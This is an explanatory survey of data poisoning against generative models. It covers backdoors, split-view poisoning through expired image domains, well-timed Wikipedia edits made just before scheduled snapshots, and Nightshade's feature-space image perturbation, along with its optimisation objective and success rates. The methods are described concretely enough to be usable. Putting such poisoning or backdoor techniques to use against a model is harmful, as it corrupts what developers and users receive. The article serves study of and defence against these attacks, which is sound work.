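# Data poisoning of paired training datasets for generative models

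## Paired training data and how poisoning works

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a model's training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, give attackers a particular opportunity because many of them learn from paired examples. Each pair joins an input, such as a caption, to the output the model should learn to produce, such as a picture. A paired dataset is a collection of these pairs, and a poisoned pair is one that an attacker has made or altered to change the trained model's behaviour.

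Data poisoning is older than generative models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, to 2006. It also lists a few cases outside the laboratory. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time spammers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to mislead its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Datasets scraped from the web are similarly open to material from the public, though *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reported no known real attack on one.

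### Kinds of pair and where they come from

Models that generate images from text are trained on image–caption pairs, most of which are scraped from the web. Scraping software records the address of each image on a page together with nearby text from the page's code, often the ALT text that a browser displays when an image fails to load. LAION-5B, a public dataset built this way, lists about five billion image addresses with captions, too many to check by hand. According to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), dataset builders typically remove only the pairs whose captions are inadequate or fail an automatic matching test. That test usually uses CLIP, a model trained on image–caption pairs that scores how well a text and an image match.

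Instruction–response pairs teach a language model to answer a request instead of merely continuing the text. Preferred–rejected pairs contain two replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and developers use them to train a model towards replies that people like. In the training pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues describe, people produce the example answers and the comparisons, and both sets are smaller and more carefully made than the raw web text used in the first training stage. Developers may draw on many contributors, and an attacker can be one of them. Translation systems learn from source–target pairs, each a sentence and its translation. These pairs come from professional translators or from web pages in two languages, and researchers have planted hidden behaviour in translation models too.

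Many developers download a public dataset, sometimes merging it with another, instead of collecting their own data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and data. Developers also use captioning models to describe images and language models to answer instructions, so that a model writes one half of each pair. An attacker can still poison these pairs, for example by altering an image so that the captioning model gives it a wrong caption.

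### What training does with a pair

A generative model is a function from inputs to outputs, and training adjusts its numerical weights, θ, until the average loss over the dataset is small:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the input half of pair i, yᵢ is the output half, N is the number of pairs, and the loss measures how far the model's output for xᵢ is from yᵢ. The formula has no term for whether yᵢ is correct or who supplied it, so the model learns to produce whatever output the dataset repeatedly pairs with an input.

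For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to yᵢ. Suppose one input occurs a times with output A and b times with output B, and let p be the model's probability for A. This input adds −a log p − b log(1 − p) to the total loss, and this contribution is smallest when p = a/(a + b). A model with no other information about the input therefore reproduces the proportions in its data.

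Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models that learn to reverse a controlled process of adding noise. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, the model estimates that noise using the caption as a guide, and the loss measures the difference between the estimate and the noise added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

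A text encoder turns the words of a caption into lists of numbers, which the model takes as input. Related words get similar numbers, so poisoned pairs about dogs can also affect what the model generates for "puppy".

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data, usually a much smaller set. It is common because training a new model from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues estimate that training the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time, or $600,000. Several later versions were fine-tuned from earlier ones. Poisoned pairs can enter during the original training or any later fine-tuning.

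### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 image–caption pairs, including 1,000 in which the caption mentions a dog and the picture shows one. An attacker has added 500 more in which the caption mentions a dog but the picture shows a cat.

The poison count, the number of poisoned examples, is 500. The poison rate, their share of all training examples, is 0.05%. This low rate understates the effect on dog prompts, because only 1,500 of the million pairs tie the word "dog" to a picture, and the attacker supplied a third of them. By the formula above, a model that simply copied proportions would draw a cat for one dog prompt in three.

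The count and the rate can give very different impressions of the same attack. In a dataset of five billion pairs, the same 500 poisoned pairs would be a poison rate of 0.00001%. Older research on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, reported thresholds as rates, and Shan and colleagues cite figures above 5% for hidden triggers and 20% for indiscriminate damage. In a dataset of a billion pairs, 5% is 50 million poisoned examples, which is why many people thought large image generators could not practically be poisoned. The number of clean pairs on the same topic is probably a more useful denominator. The toy example's figure of 1,000 is realistic, since the word "dog" goes with roughly 0.1% of the data in the sets that Shan and colleagues describe.

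The proportion of mismatched pairs gives only a baseline for how often a model draws the wrong thing, and real models can differ from it greatly. Shan and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each topic under attack. They then added 500 mismatched pairs. Based on proportion alone, about 18% of images would be wrong (500 out of 2,760). The model failed to draw the requested thing in 77% of cases according to an automatic classifier and 82% according to human judgement.

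Some of that gap comes from how the pairs and errors were counted. The 2,260 includes pairs about related words, so the attacker's share of captions with the exact word was higher than 18%. The classifier also counted any wrong picture, including the occasional errors of a clean model. The rest of the gap seems to be real. Shan and colleagues explain that clean pictures of dogs differ in pose, background and wording, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, while the attacker's pairs all change the weights in the same direction. This also helps explain why models tolerate large amounts of accidental mislabelling, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but fail under a tiny amount of deliberate mislabelling. Random mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer is still the most common.

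### Mismatched pairs, matched pairs and backdoors

A picture of a cat captioned "dog" is a dirty-label poison, a pair whose image and caption do not match. A person who looked at it would notice the mismatch, and CLIP might too. In a clean-label poison, the image and caption look correctly matched to a person, but the pair teaches the model a wrong association. For example, the picture shows a dog and the caption mentions a dog, but the attacker has changed the pixels slightly so that the picture resembles a cat to the model.

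Clean labels are defined in two ways. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) bases the definition on whether the attacker manipulates the label, while Fendley and colleagues base it on whether a human labeller would judge the label correct. The two definitions usually agree, but not always for web data. Someone who takes over an image's address can replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat and leave the caption alone. The attacker has not touched the label, but it obviously no longer matches the image. The human labeller's test is more useful for filtering a dataset, because filtering depends on how the finished pair looks.

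The cat-for-dog attack affects everyone who asks for a dog, whereas a backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2017 on image classifiers. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a category of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that category to any image with the patch and classified other images normally. In a text model, the trigger can be a fixed word, but Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers based on sentence structure or some other property of the text, which leave a defender no fixed string to search for.

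To use a backdoor, the attacker needs the trigger to appear in the model's input as well as in its training data. The attacker can type the trigger or choose a cue that ordinary users will supply by accident. The advantage for the attacker is that the model passes normal tests, which do not contain the trigger.

### What attackers control and what they want

Attackers on paired data rarely control everything, and published attacks differ a good deal in what they assume about the attacker. In one scenario from Carlini and colleagues, the attacker controls only the image because the dataset's published index fixes the caption. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker can supply both image and caption, which anyone can do by posting a picture online with a description, but cannot see the training process or influence which pages the scraper visits.

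Sometimes the attacker controls little more than timing. Editors on Wikipedia revert vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit at a random moment will probably miss the periodic copies that dataset builders take. Carlini and colleagues found that these copies follow a predictable order, and an edit made just before the copy survives in it even after the live page is back to normal. (Wikipedia text is not paired data, but the weakness belongs to any dataset that copies public pages on a schedule.)

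Some studies assume a much more powerful attacker. Several early backdoor attacks on diffusion models required the attacker to change the training procedure itself. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the victim runs an unmodified procedure on bad data. Success with control over training is weak evidence that an attacker who can only publish data on a website would also succeed.

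As for aims, four recur in work on generative models:

- wrong outputs for a topic, as with the dogs;
- a backdoor, for instance a phrase that switches off a language model's refusals;
- hidden promotion, where the model works a logo, a brand or an opinion into outputs that are otherwise fine;
- general damage, so that the model gets worse at everything.

General damage is the easiest to notice because it lowers scores on ordinary quality measures. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from general damage to backdoors that preserve normal accuracy.

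*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) formalises the distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack maximises the probability that the poisoned model's output differs from the clean model's. A targeted attack maximises the probability of one specific harmful output. For a classifier with two categories, the two attacks are equivalent because there is only one other answer to give. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, about 10⁴⁷⁰. Almost all changes to such an output are harmless, so proof that a model's outputs seldom change is weak evidence that it will not produce the one output the attacker wants.

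Hidden promotion fits neither definition well, because the attacker needs the output to have a certain property, such as a favourable mention of a product, but does not need an exact output. It fits Fendley and colleagues' "meta-task" category, in which a separate function checks each output for the property.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

Poisoning is easy to confuse with prompt injection because both can start with malicious text on a web page, but prompt injection acts on a finished model. An assistant opens a page to answer a question and follows instructions it finds there. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this happens because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attack doesn't change the model's weights or affect an assistant that never opens the page.

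Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and changes the model's weights. Once a model has trained on a poisoned pair, deleting the source page does not repair it, and any user may encounter the effect. A backdoor resembles a mixture of the two because someone supplies the trigger while the finished model is running. But the trigger works only because of the training data, and a clean model would respond normally to the same words.

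### Attack success rates

Studies of poisoning usually report an attack success rate, the share of test outputs that show the effect the attacker wanted. Each study has its own criteria for what counts as showing the effect, and these criteria greatly affect the reported rate.

Shan and colleagues measured failure in two ways. They had CLIP sort 1,000 generated images into a fixed list of objects or styles and counted the images it placed outside the requested category. They also recruited 185 people and counted the images that these raters found "not accurate at all" or "not very accurate" for the prompt. With 1,000 mismatched pairs in the training set, the model trained from scratch had a failure rate of 92% by CLIP and 98% by human raters. Unpoisoned models had failure rates of up to 8% by CLIP, so the baseline for that measure is above zero. Both measures test whether the model lost the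 requested concept, but not whether it replaced it with the attacker's, for example by generating a cat when asked for a dog.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine success rates for attacks that work through prompts. Their cases do not include poisoning, but the same reasoning applies. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measurements are valid. In one published comparison, a method scored 89% against another's 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A poisoning study would inflate its rate in the same way if it generated many images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success when any one of them showed the intended effect.

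Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a success, are harder to see. If the true success rate is α, and the judge passes real successes with probability t and failures with probability f, the expected measured rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

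Fendley and colleagues found in their review that poisoning research has few standard measures across tasks. An 80% result in a study of image generators and an 80% result in a study of chatbots may therefore measure different things. Comparisons within one study, using the same prompts and the same judge, are safer, as long as the judge's errors do not depend on which model it is scoring.

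## Expired web domains in image–caption datasets

Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training dataset. In a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get poisoned data into one. For datasets of image–caption pairs, one cheap way to do this was to buy expired web domains.

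### Two visits to the same address

LAION-400M is a public dataset of about 408 million image–caption pairs. LAION, the German non-profit that publishes it, distributes the captions and the web addresses of the images, but not the images themselves. Other publishers do the same, partly because of storage (the images in the larger LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes) and partly because of privacy and copyright. Developers who want to train on the dataset use a program to download each image from the site where LAION found it.

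The publisher's software might find a photograph of an apple at a web address and record the address and the caption. Later, perhaps years later, a developer's software visits the same address and saves whatever the server returns. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what the address returns between the two visits, so that the publisher and the developer get different pictures for the same caption.

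The publisher runs its quality checks, such as the CLIP test of whether an image matches its caption, when it compiles the list. A pair that passes stays on the list regardless of what its address returns when someone later downloads the dataset.

An attacker can gain control of an image's web address by buying its expired domain. Website owners rent domain names for fixed periods, and when they stop paying, anyone can register the name and answer every request sent to it. The buyer doesn't need to know when a developer will download the dataset, because the domain will serve the new picture to every developer who does so while the buyer keeps paying. The buyer cannot edit the captions or add links to the dataset's list, but the list is public, so an attacker can search it for lapsed domains whose images have captions on a chosen subject.

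### What the lapsed domains cost

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, using two data centres each time. They counted a domain as expired only if none of the four lookups found an entry for it in the domain name system. By this test, 0.71% of LAION-400M, or about 2.9 million images, was on expired domains. This figure excludes lapsed domains that someone else had already bought, because they had working entries again.

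Expired domains are not always for sale at ordinary prices, so the researchers also calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000, excluding domains held by resellers. The table gives their results for six datasets. The last column is their minimum share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | As a number of images |
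|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 200 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

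Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. This is broadly true of the percentages, but an attacker could control many more images in the recent datasets. For an attacker who needed a fixed number of images, they would have cost less to obtain through the large recent datasets.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset by spending less than $60 a year on expired domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Not all of them would be useful, because the attacker would have to use the captions that come with the domains.

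A new dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper when COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, and they checked it that day. An attacker could already have bought the expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the image–caption pairs, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

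The paper's reviewers complained that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked it. After their warning, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let a developer's software reject images that have changed.

### Dead links since then

Later studies have counted dead links, a looser measure than expired domains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that 21.4% of the links (2.7 million) in the smallest version of CommonPool, another large collection of image links and captions, failed in April 2025, although all of them had worked in March 2023. About 1.5 million of the failed links were on websites that returned no images at all. Some of those domains had probably expired, but others may have started to block automated visitors or require a login.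 Lack of permission accounted for 19% of the download errors.

A link that returns a file may not return the original one. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) tested this on web pages that experts had cited as evidence, so its figures do not describe image links directly. Judging by server status codes alone, 11.8% of the cited addresses were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when the study also counted addresses that returned a success code but led to an error message, a substitute page or a parked page (a placeholder on an unused domain). An image link would likewise appear to work if the domain's new owner had planted a different picture there.

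None of these figures measures how many images an attacker could buy today. That would require checking which domains have lapsed and what they cost. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2022 and 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

### Who was still downloading

Buying an expired domain affects only developers who download the dataset afterwards. Many of these datasets were years old by 2022, so most interested developers might already have had copies. To find out whether developers were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one they monitored, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged incoming requests.

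The researchers' server answered every image request with a "not found" error instead of a poisoned image. This error makes download programs skip the picture, as they would have if nobody had bought the domain. On the home page, the researchers explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other automated visitors. The researchers therefore counted a network address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the six purchased domains, including at least one from each. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC-3M, these rules cut the monthly count from 2,401 addresses to 64.

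Even so, over six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Two other details suggest that these were dataset downloads. Many visitors requested the images in the same random order as the published list, and 77% of the traffic carried the identifying text of img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets.

The true number of downloads was probably higher. The 90% test could miss developers who spread a download across several network addresses, or who fetched only part of a dataset, which was common with the largest ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists of images selected almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, so its users are exposed to any lapsed domains that host those images. However, a download does not mean that anyone trained a model, let alone released one.

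How much this matters for today's image generators is unclear. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION's datasets as highly influential but notes that developers now disclose less about their training data. Researchers still build new training sets for image generators from older public collections. For *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues wrote new captions for about 325.5 million images from DataComp, the project that produced CommonPool. LAION has replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists of suspected child abuse material. The new version is still a list of links, so developers download the pictures after LAION has checked them.

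### The test on CLIP

Controlling some of the images helps an attacker only if a model learns from them. Earlier experiments had poisoned models trained on about three million pairs and let the attacker write the captions. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attack would still work in a dataset more than 100 times larger, with the captions unchanged.

The model tested, CLIP, converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers. Training moves the numbers for a picture closer to those for its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of possible labels and picks the closest one.

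The first goal was to make CLIP mislabel a particular picture. The researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on domains for sale. The domains for all ten labels together cost less than $1,000. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced the 1,000 images for each label with copies of a single unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged.

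After training on the altered dataset, CLIP gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures. The 1,000 replaced images for each label made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

The second goal was to make the safety filter distributed with the image generator Stable Diffusion classify harmless pictures as "unsafe". That filter uses CLIP to compare a picture with a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. The researchers again chose ten pictures and paired 1,000 copies of each with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The main text gives a success rate above 90%, while the appendix gives 90%, or nine of the ten pictures.

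These samples are small. If the ten attempts were independent, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. But the attempts were not fully independent, because the researchers tested all 20 pictures in a single training run, since training CLIP is expensive. That run contained up to 20,000 replaced images, or about 0.005% of the dataset, although each target had only 1,000 of its own. The experiment is good evidence that the attack can work at this scale, but it provides only weak evidence of the success rate.

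Carlini and colleagues attacked CLIP, which cannot generate images, and did not train an image generator. Split-view poisoning can also deliver poisoned pairs to generators, because a generator trained on the same download would receive the same replaced pictures with the same captions. The 60% and 90% success rates against CLIP do not apply to generators.

One reason is that the CLIP attack had an easier task. Each target was a single picture, and the rest of the dataset probably contained little that would tie that picture to its correct label. To change what a generator draws for "apple", an attacker's pairs would have to compete with every genuine picture of an apple in the dataset. Shan and colleagues damaged a generator with mismatched pairs, but theirs competed with only about 2,260 clean pairs per topic. LAION-400M may well contain far more pictures of any common object.

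A poisoned CLIP could also affect a generator indirectly, since developers use CLIP to choose training pairs and to screen generated images. The "unsafe" test is direct evidence that a poisoned CLIP can make a safety filter block harmless images. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether a poisoned CLIP would let bad training pairs through.

### Frontrunning an encyclopedia snapshot

In a split-view attack, the attacker has to control an address until developers download from it. In frontrunning poisoning, which uses the well-timed Wikipedia edits described earlier, the attacker needs control for only a few minutes, because the scheduled snapshot keeps the edit even if editors later revert it.

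Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this would work, using only Wikipedia's published edit history. They could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot would reach a given article, and about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. By their conservative estimate, an attacker could have placed edits in 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers doubt that anyone could edit that many articles in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive users.

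Some paired datasets draw on Wikipedia. WikiQA pairs questions with answers, and some image–caption datasets link to many pictures from Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia is only a small part of the huge text collections used to train recent language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection and examines public comment sections as another way to poison training data.

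The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything online. They replaced real comments in saved web pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through standard text extraction and filtering software. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted text survived extraction, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share. An attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach that figure. Unlike in frontrunning, the attacker cannot know which pages will end up in the dataset.

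### The search for real attacks

For years, anyone could have bought these domains, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned a dataset this way. They searched for domains whose pictures and ownership had both changed since the dataset's release.

The original pictures were available for CC-3M. Among the domains with more than ten images, one matched the pattern of split-view poisoning. It belonged to a reseller whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. The reseller probably had no interest in training data, but anyone who downloaded CC-3M at that point would have saved adverts under unrelated captions. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to an image file, found two more domains. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a time and had re-encoded the pictures.

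LAION-400M was harder to check. Its builders had kept only a CLIP embedding of each original image, and by August 2022, 183 million images on 4.2 million domains had changed, so the researchers could inspect only a sample. They looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This is reasonable evidence against a large, crude attack on either dataset. It is weak evidence against a small attack, because the LAION sample covered roughly one in a thousand of the domains with changed images, while the CLIP test needed only 1,000 pictures per target. The search covered only two of the datasets, and it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without taking over its domain.

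No confirmed case of split-view poisoning seems to have emerged since. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still lists the work of Carlini and colleagues as an "exercise". Criminals do buy many expired domains for other purposes. According to ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers*, the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, some of them legitimate. The abuses it found were malware, scams, illegal streaming and gambling. One group had spent over $7 million on more than 10,000 domains, or around $700 each, so people already in this trade could easily afford a split-view attack. It is hard to know whether any of them has tried one, because a developer who saves a replaced picture usually has no copy of the original to compare it with.

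## Nightshade: altered images that change what a word produces

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could get chosen pictures into a public dataset, but the model they poisoned, CLIP, does not generate images. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago attacked image generators directly. Their attack, Nightshade, makes small changes to a picture of, for example, a dog. The picture still looks like a dog and its caption is accurate, but a generator trained on such pictures learns to produce a cat when asked for a dog. Unusually for a poisoning attack, its inventors released it for public use, as a tool for artists who do not want companies to train on their work.

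### Few pictures for each word

A generator may train on hundreds of millions of pairs, but only a small share concern any one subject. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity, where a concept is roughly a noun that a picture can illustrate. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a set of 600 million pairs selected for visual appeal. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the set.

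Pictures of related things also affect what a model learns about a word, so the researchers made a second count that included related words. They treated two words as related if the distance between them, measured with CLIP's text encoder, was under 4.8, a cut-off based on the distances between known synonyms. The counts rose, but over 92% of concepts were still linked to less than 0.2% of the pairs.

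Even words that people often use in image prompts vary widely in how often they appear in the captions. "Night" occurs in 0.22% of the captions, or 1.69% counting related words. "Alien" occurs in 0.0087%, or 0.012% counting related words. An attacker who wants to change what "alien" produces therefore has far fewer genuine pictures to compete with than one who targets "night".

### Mismatched pairs as a baseline

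Shan and colleagues first tried a crude dirty-label attack, with 500 mismatched pairs against about 2,260 related clean ones. The poisoned model failed 77% of the time as judged by CLIP and 82% as judged by humans, far more than the 18% that simple proportions predict. If the model copies proportions but gives each mismatched pair w times the weight of a clean one, the expected failure rate is 500w / (500w + 2,260). A failure rate of 77% then requires a w of about 15, and 82% requires about 21. These estimates are rough because they assume the poison caused every failure.

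Shan and colleagues argue that poisoned pairs get extra weight because they are consistent and the clean pairs are noisy. If so, an attacker should be able to increase w by making the poisoned pairs even more consistent. Nightshade does this and also removes the visible mismatch between image and caption.

### How Nightshade alters an image

Before Stable Diffusion or a similar generator trains on a picture, a separate program called the feature extractor compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its features. The generator then learns which features go with which captions. Developers normally leave the extractor unchanged while they train the generator (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). An attacker with a copy of a public model can therefore work out in advance which features a similar generator will receive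 for a given picture.

In Nightshade, the attacker starts with ordinary captioned pictures and keeps those whose captions the text encoder places closest to the targeted word. If the word is "dog", the attacker wants captions that are plainly about a dog, because captions that mention one only in passing would spread the effect over several other words.

The attacker then chooses a second concept, such as "cat", and uses an image generator to make pictures of it, called anchor images. Generated pictures of cats tend to show typical cats in plain view, so they resemble one another more than photographs from the web do. If the attacker moves every dog picture towards these anchors, all the poisoned pairs train the model on nearly the same wrong association.

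Finally, the attacker's software matches each dog picture with an anchor and searches for a small change to the pixels that solves this problem:

minimise over δ: D( F(x + δ), F(xₐ) ), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture of the dog, δ is the change to its pixels, and xₐ is the anchor image of the cat. F is the feature extractor, and D is the distance between the features of the altered dog picture, F(x + δ), and those of the cat picture, F(xₐ). The value p limits how visible the change may be. Shan and colleagues measure |δ| with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, because a change can affect many pixels and still be hard to notice.

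When D is small, the extractor turns the altered dog into nearly the same features as the cat. The generator then receives cat features with a dog caption, just as it would from a mismatched pair. Because a person still sees a dog, Nightshade is a clean-label attack. (Shan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting the altered images, and other researchers later built a tool called LightShed to recognise and remove the changes.)

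Ding and colleagues checked whether the attack works as intended by examining cross-attention in poisoned models. Cross-attention is the part of a generator that links words to regions of the picture, and it can be displayed as a map of the regions associated with each word. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 20,000 pairs, 200 of which linked "bird" with the features of chandeliers. When prompted for a bird, the model drew a chandelier, and the map for "bird" highlighted the chandelier. In a second model they poisoned "fish" instead, and the map for "bird" still outlined a bird. This is evidence that the attacker's chosen concept replaces the original, which the usual success rates do not show.

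### Results on four models

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pairs and further trained three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on a smaller set of pairs.

With 50 Nightshade images for a concept, the attack succeeded about 70–80% of the time. With 200, it succeeded over 84% of the time on every model. Against 2,260 clean pairs, the 50-image success rate would mean that each poisoned image had as much effect as roughly 105 to 180 clean ones, compared with 15 to 21 for the crude attack's mismatched pairs. Most of Nightshade's advantage over the crude attack therefore seems to come from its choice of captions and anchors. Hiding the change does not increase the effect and probably reduces it.

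The figures for the three existing models need more caution. Those models had already been trained on hundreds of millions of clean pairs, but the new training set was small, with 100,000 clean pairs according to the paper's main text and 50,000 according to its appendix. If the set was a random sample of LAION-Aesthetics, a word found in 0.04% of captions would appear in only about 40 of 100,000. In that case, 50 poisoned images would outnumber the clean ones for most concepts in the new data. The experiments are good evidence that a few dozen poisoned images can spoil a concept during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that they could do so in the much larger dataset that a developer uses to train a model from scratch.

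An attacker may not know which model the victim will train, so the researchers also made poisoned images with one model's feature extractor and trained a different model on them. The attack's success rate fell for most pairs of models but stayed above 70% with 200 poisoned images. Some of this transfer is expected because related models share components. For example, according to Ding and colleagues, versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion use the same encoder to turn pictures into features.

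The effect also spreads to related words. Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept with 200 images, then tested that concept and about 2,000 others, grouped by their distance from it in the text encoder.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Concepts tested | Attack success with 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 96% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 94% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 79% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 36% |
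| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% |

The errors in the last row are within the range for a clean model, so most words were probably unaffected. But closely related words were affected almost as much as the poisoned word, so a user cannot avoid the damage by typing "puppy" or "husky" instead of "dog", and a developer cannot repair it by blocking one word. The damage also spreads between related art style prompts. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the results for an artist known for fantasy pictures, although the poisoned captions did not include the artist's name.

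Several poisoned concepts can exist in the same model. When a prompt contained two of them, the generated image showed both effects.

### A newer test in ten languages

Shan and Ding worked in the same laboratory and share several co-authors, so a test by another group is useful. Kakebayashi and Mori reported one in *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and up to 1,000 mismatched ones. They used four pairs of concepts, including dog and cat, and wrote all the poisoned captions in English, then prompted the models for the poisoned concepts in ten languages. They used CLIP to evaluate the images, and its results matched human inspection 91.2% of the time.

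The English poison also affected the nine other languages. On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack succeeded more often in each of them than in English. With 250 poisoned pairs, the success rate was over 50% in Indonesian and Japanese. The researchers had excluded any combination of language and concept that the clean model could not draw, so the result is not simply due to the model failing to understand the prompts.

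A language's linguistic distance from English predicted its vulnerability, with a correlation of 0.86 across a small sample of nine languages, but the amount of training data in the language did not significantly predict it. Kakebayashi and Mori attribute the vulnerability to the text encoder, which had learned mostly from English and placed Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts far from prompts with the same meaning in other languages. After they trained the encoder on a million examples in Indonesian, the attack's success rate with 100 poisoned pairs fell from 29.8% to 0.8%. In Japanese it fell from 24.9% to 1.2%.

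The corresponding rate for English was 0.8%, far below the 70–80% that Shan and colleagues report for 50 Nightshade images. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different concepts and training data, but it suggests that ordinary mismatched pairs are a much weaker attack on an existing model, and that the result for 50 images depends heavily on Nightshade's optimisation.

All three studies used generators from 2022 and 2023. None tested a current commercial model, and the 2026 study used the same two versions of Stable Diffusion as the earlier work. Newer generators may respond differently, for instance because many developers now replace web captions with machine-written ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the clearest test is to train the same model with and without the poisoned data, and only the developer of a closed model can do that.

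### From single words to general collapse

An attack on one word has little effect on most others, but many attacks at once can damage the whole model. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 images for each, and measured image quality by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. The model's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, which is worse than the 35.5 scored on the same test by AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017.

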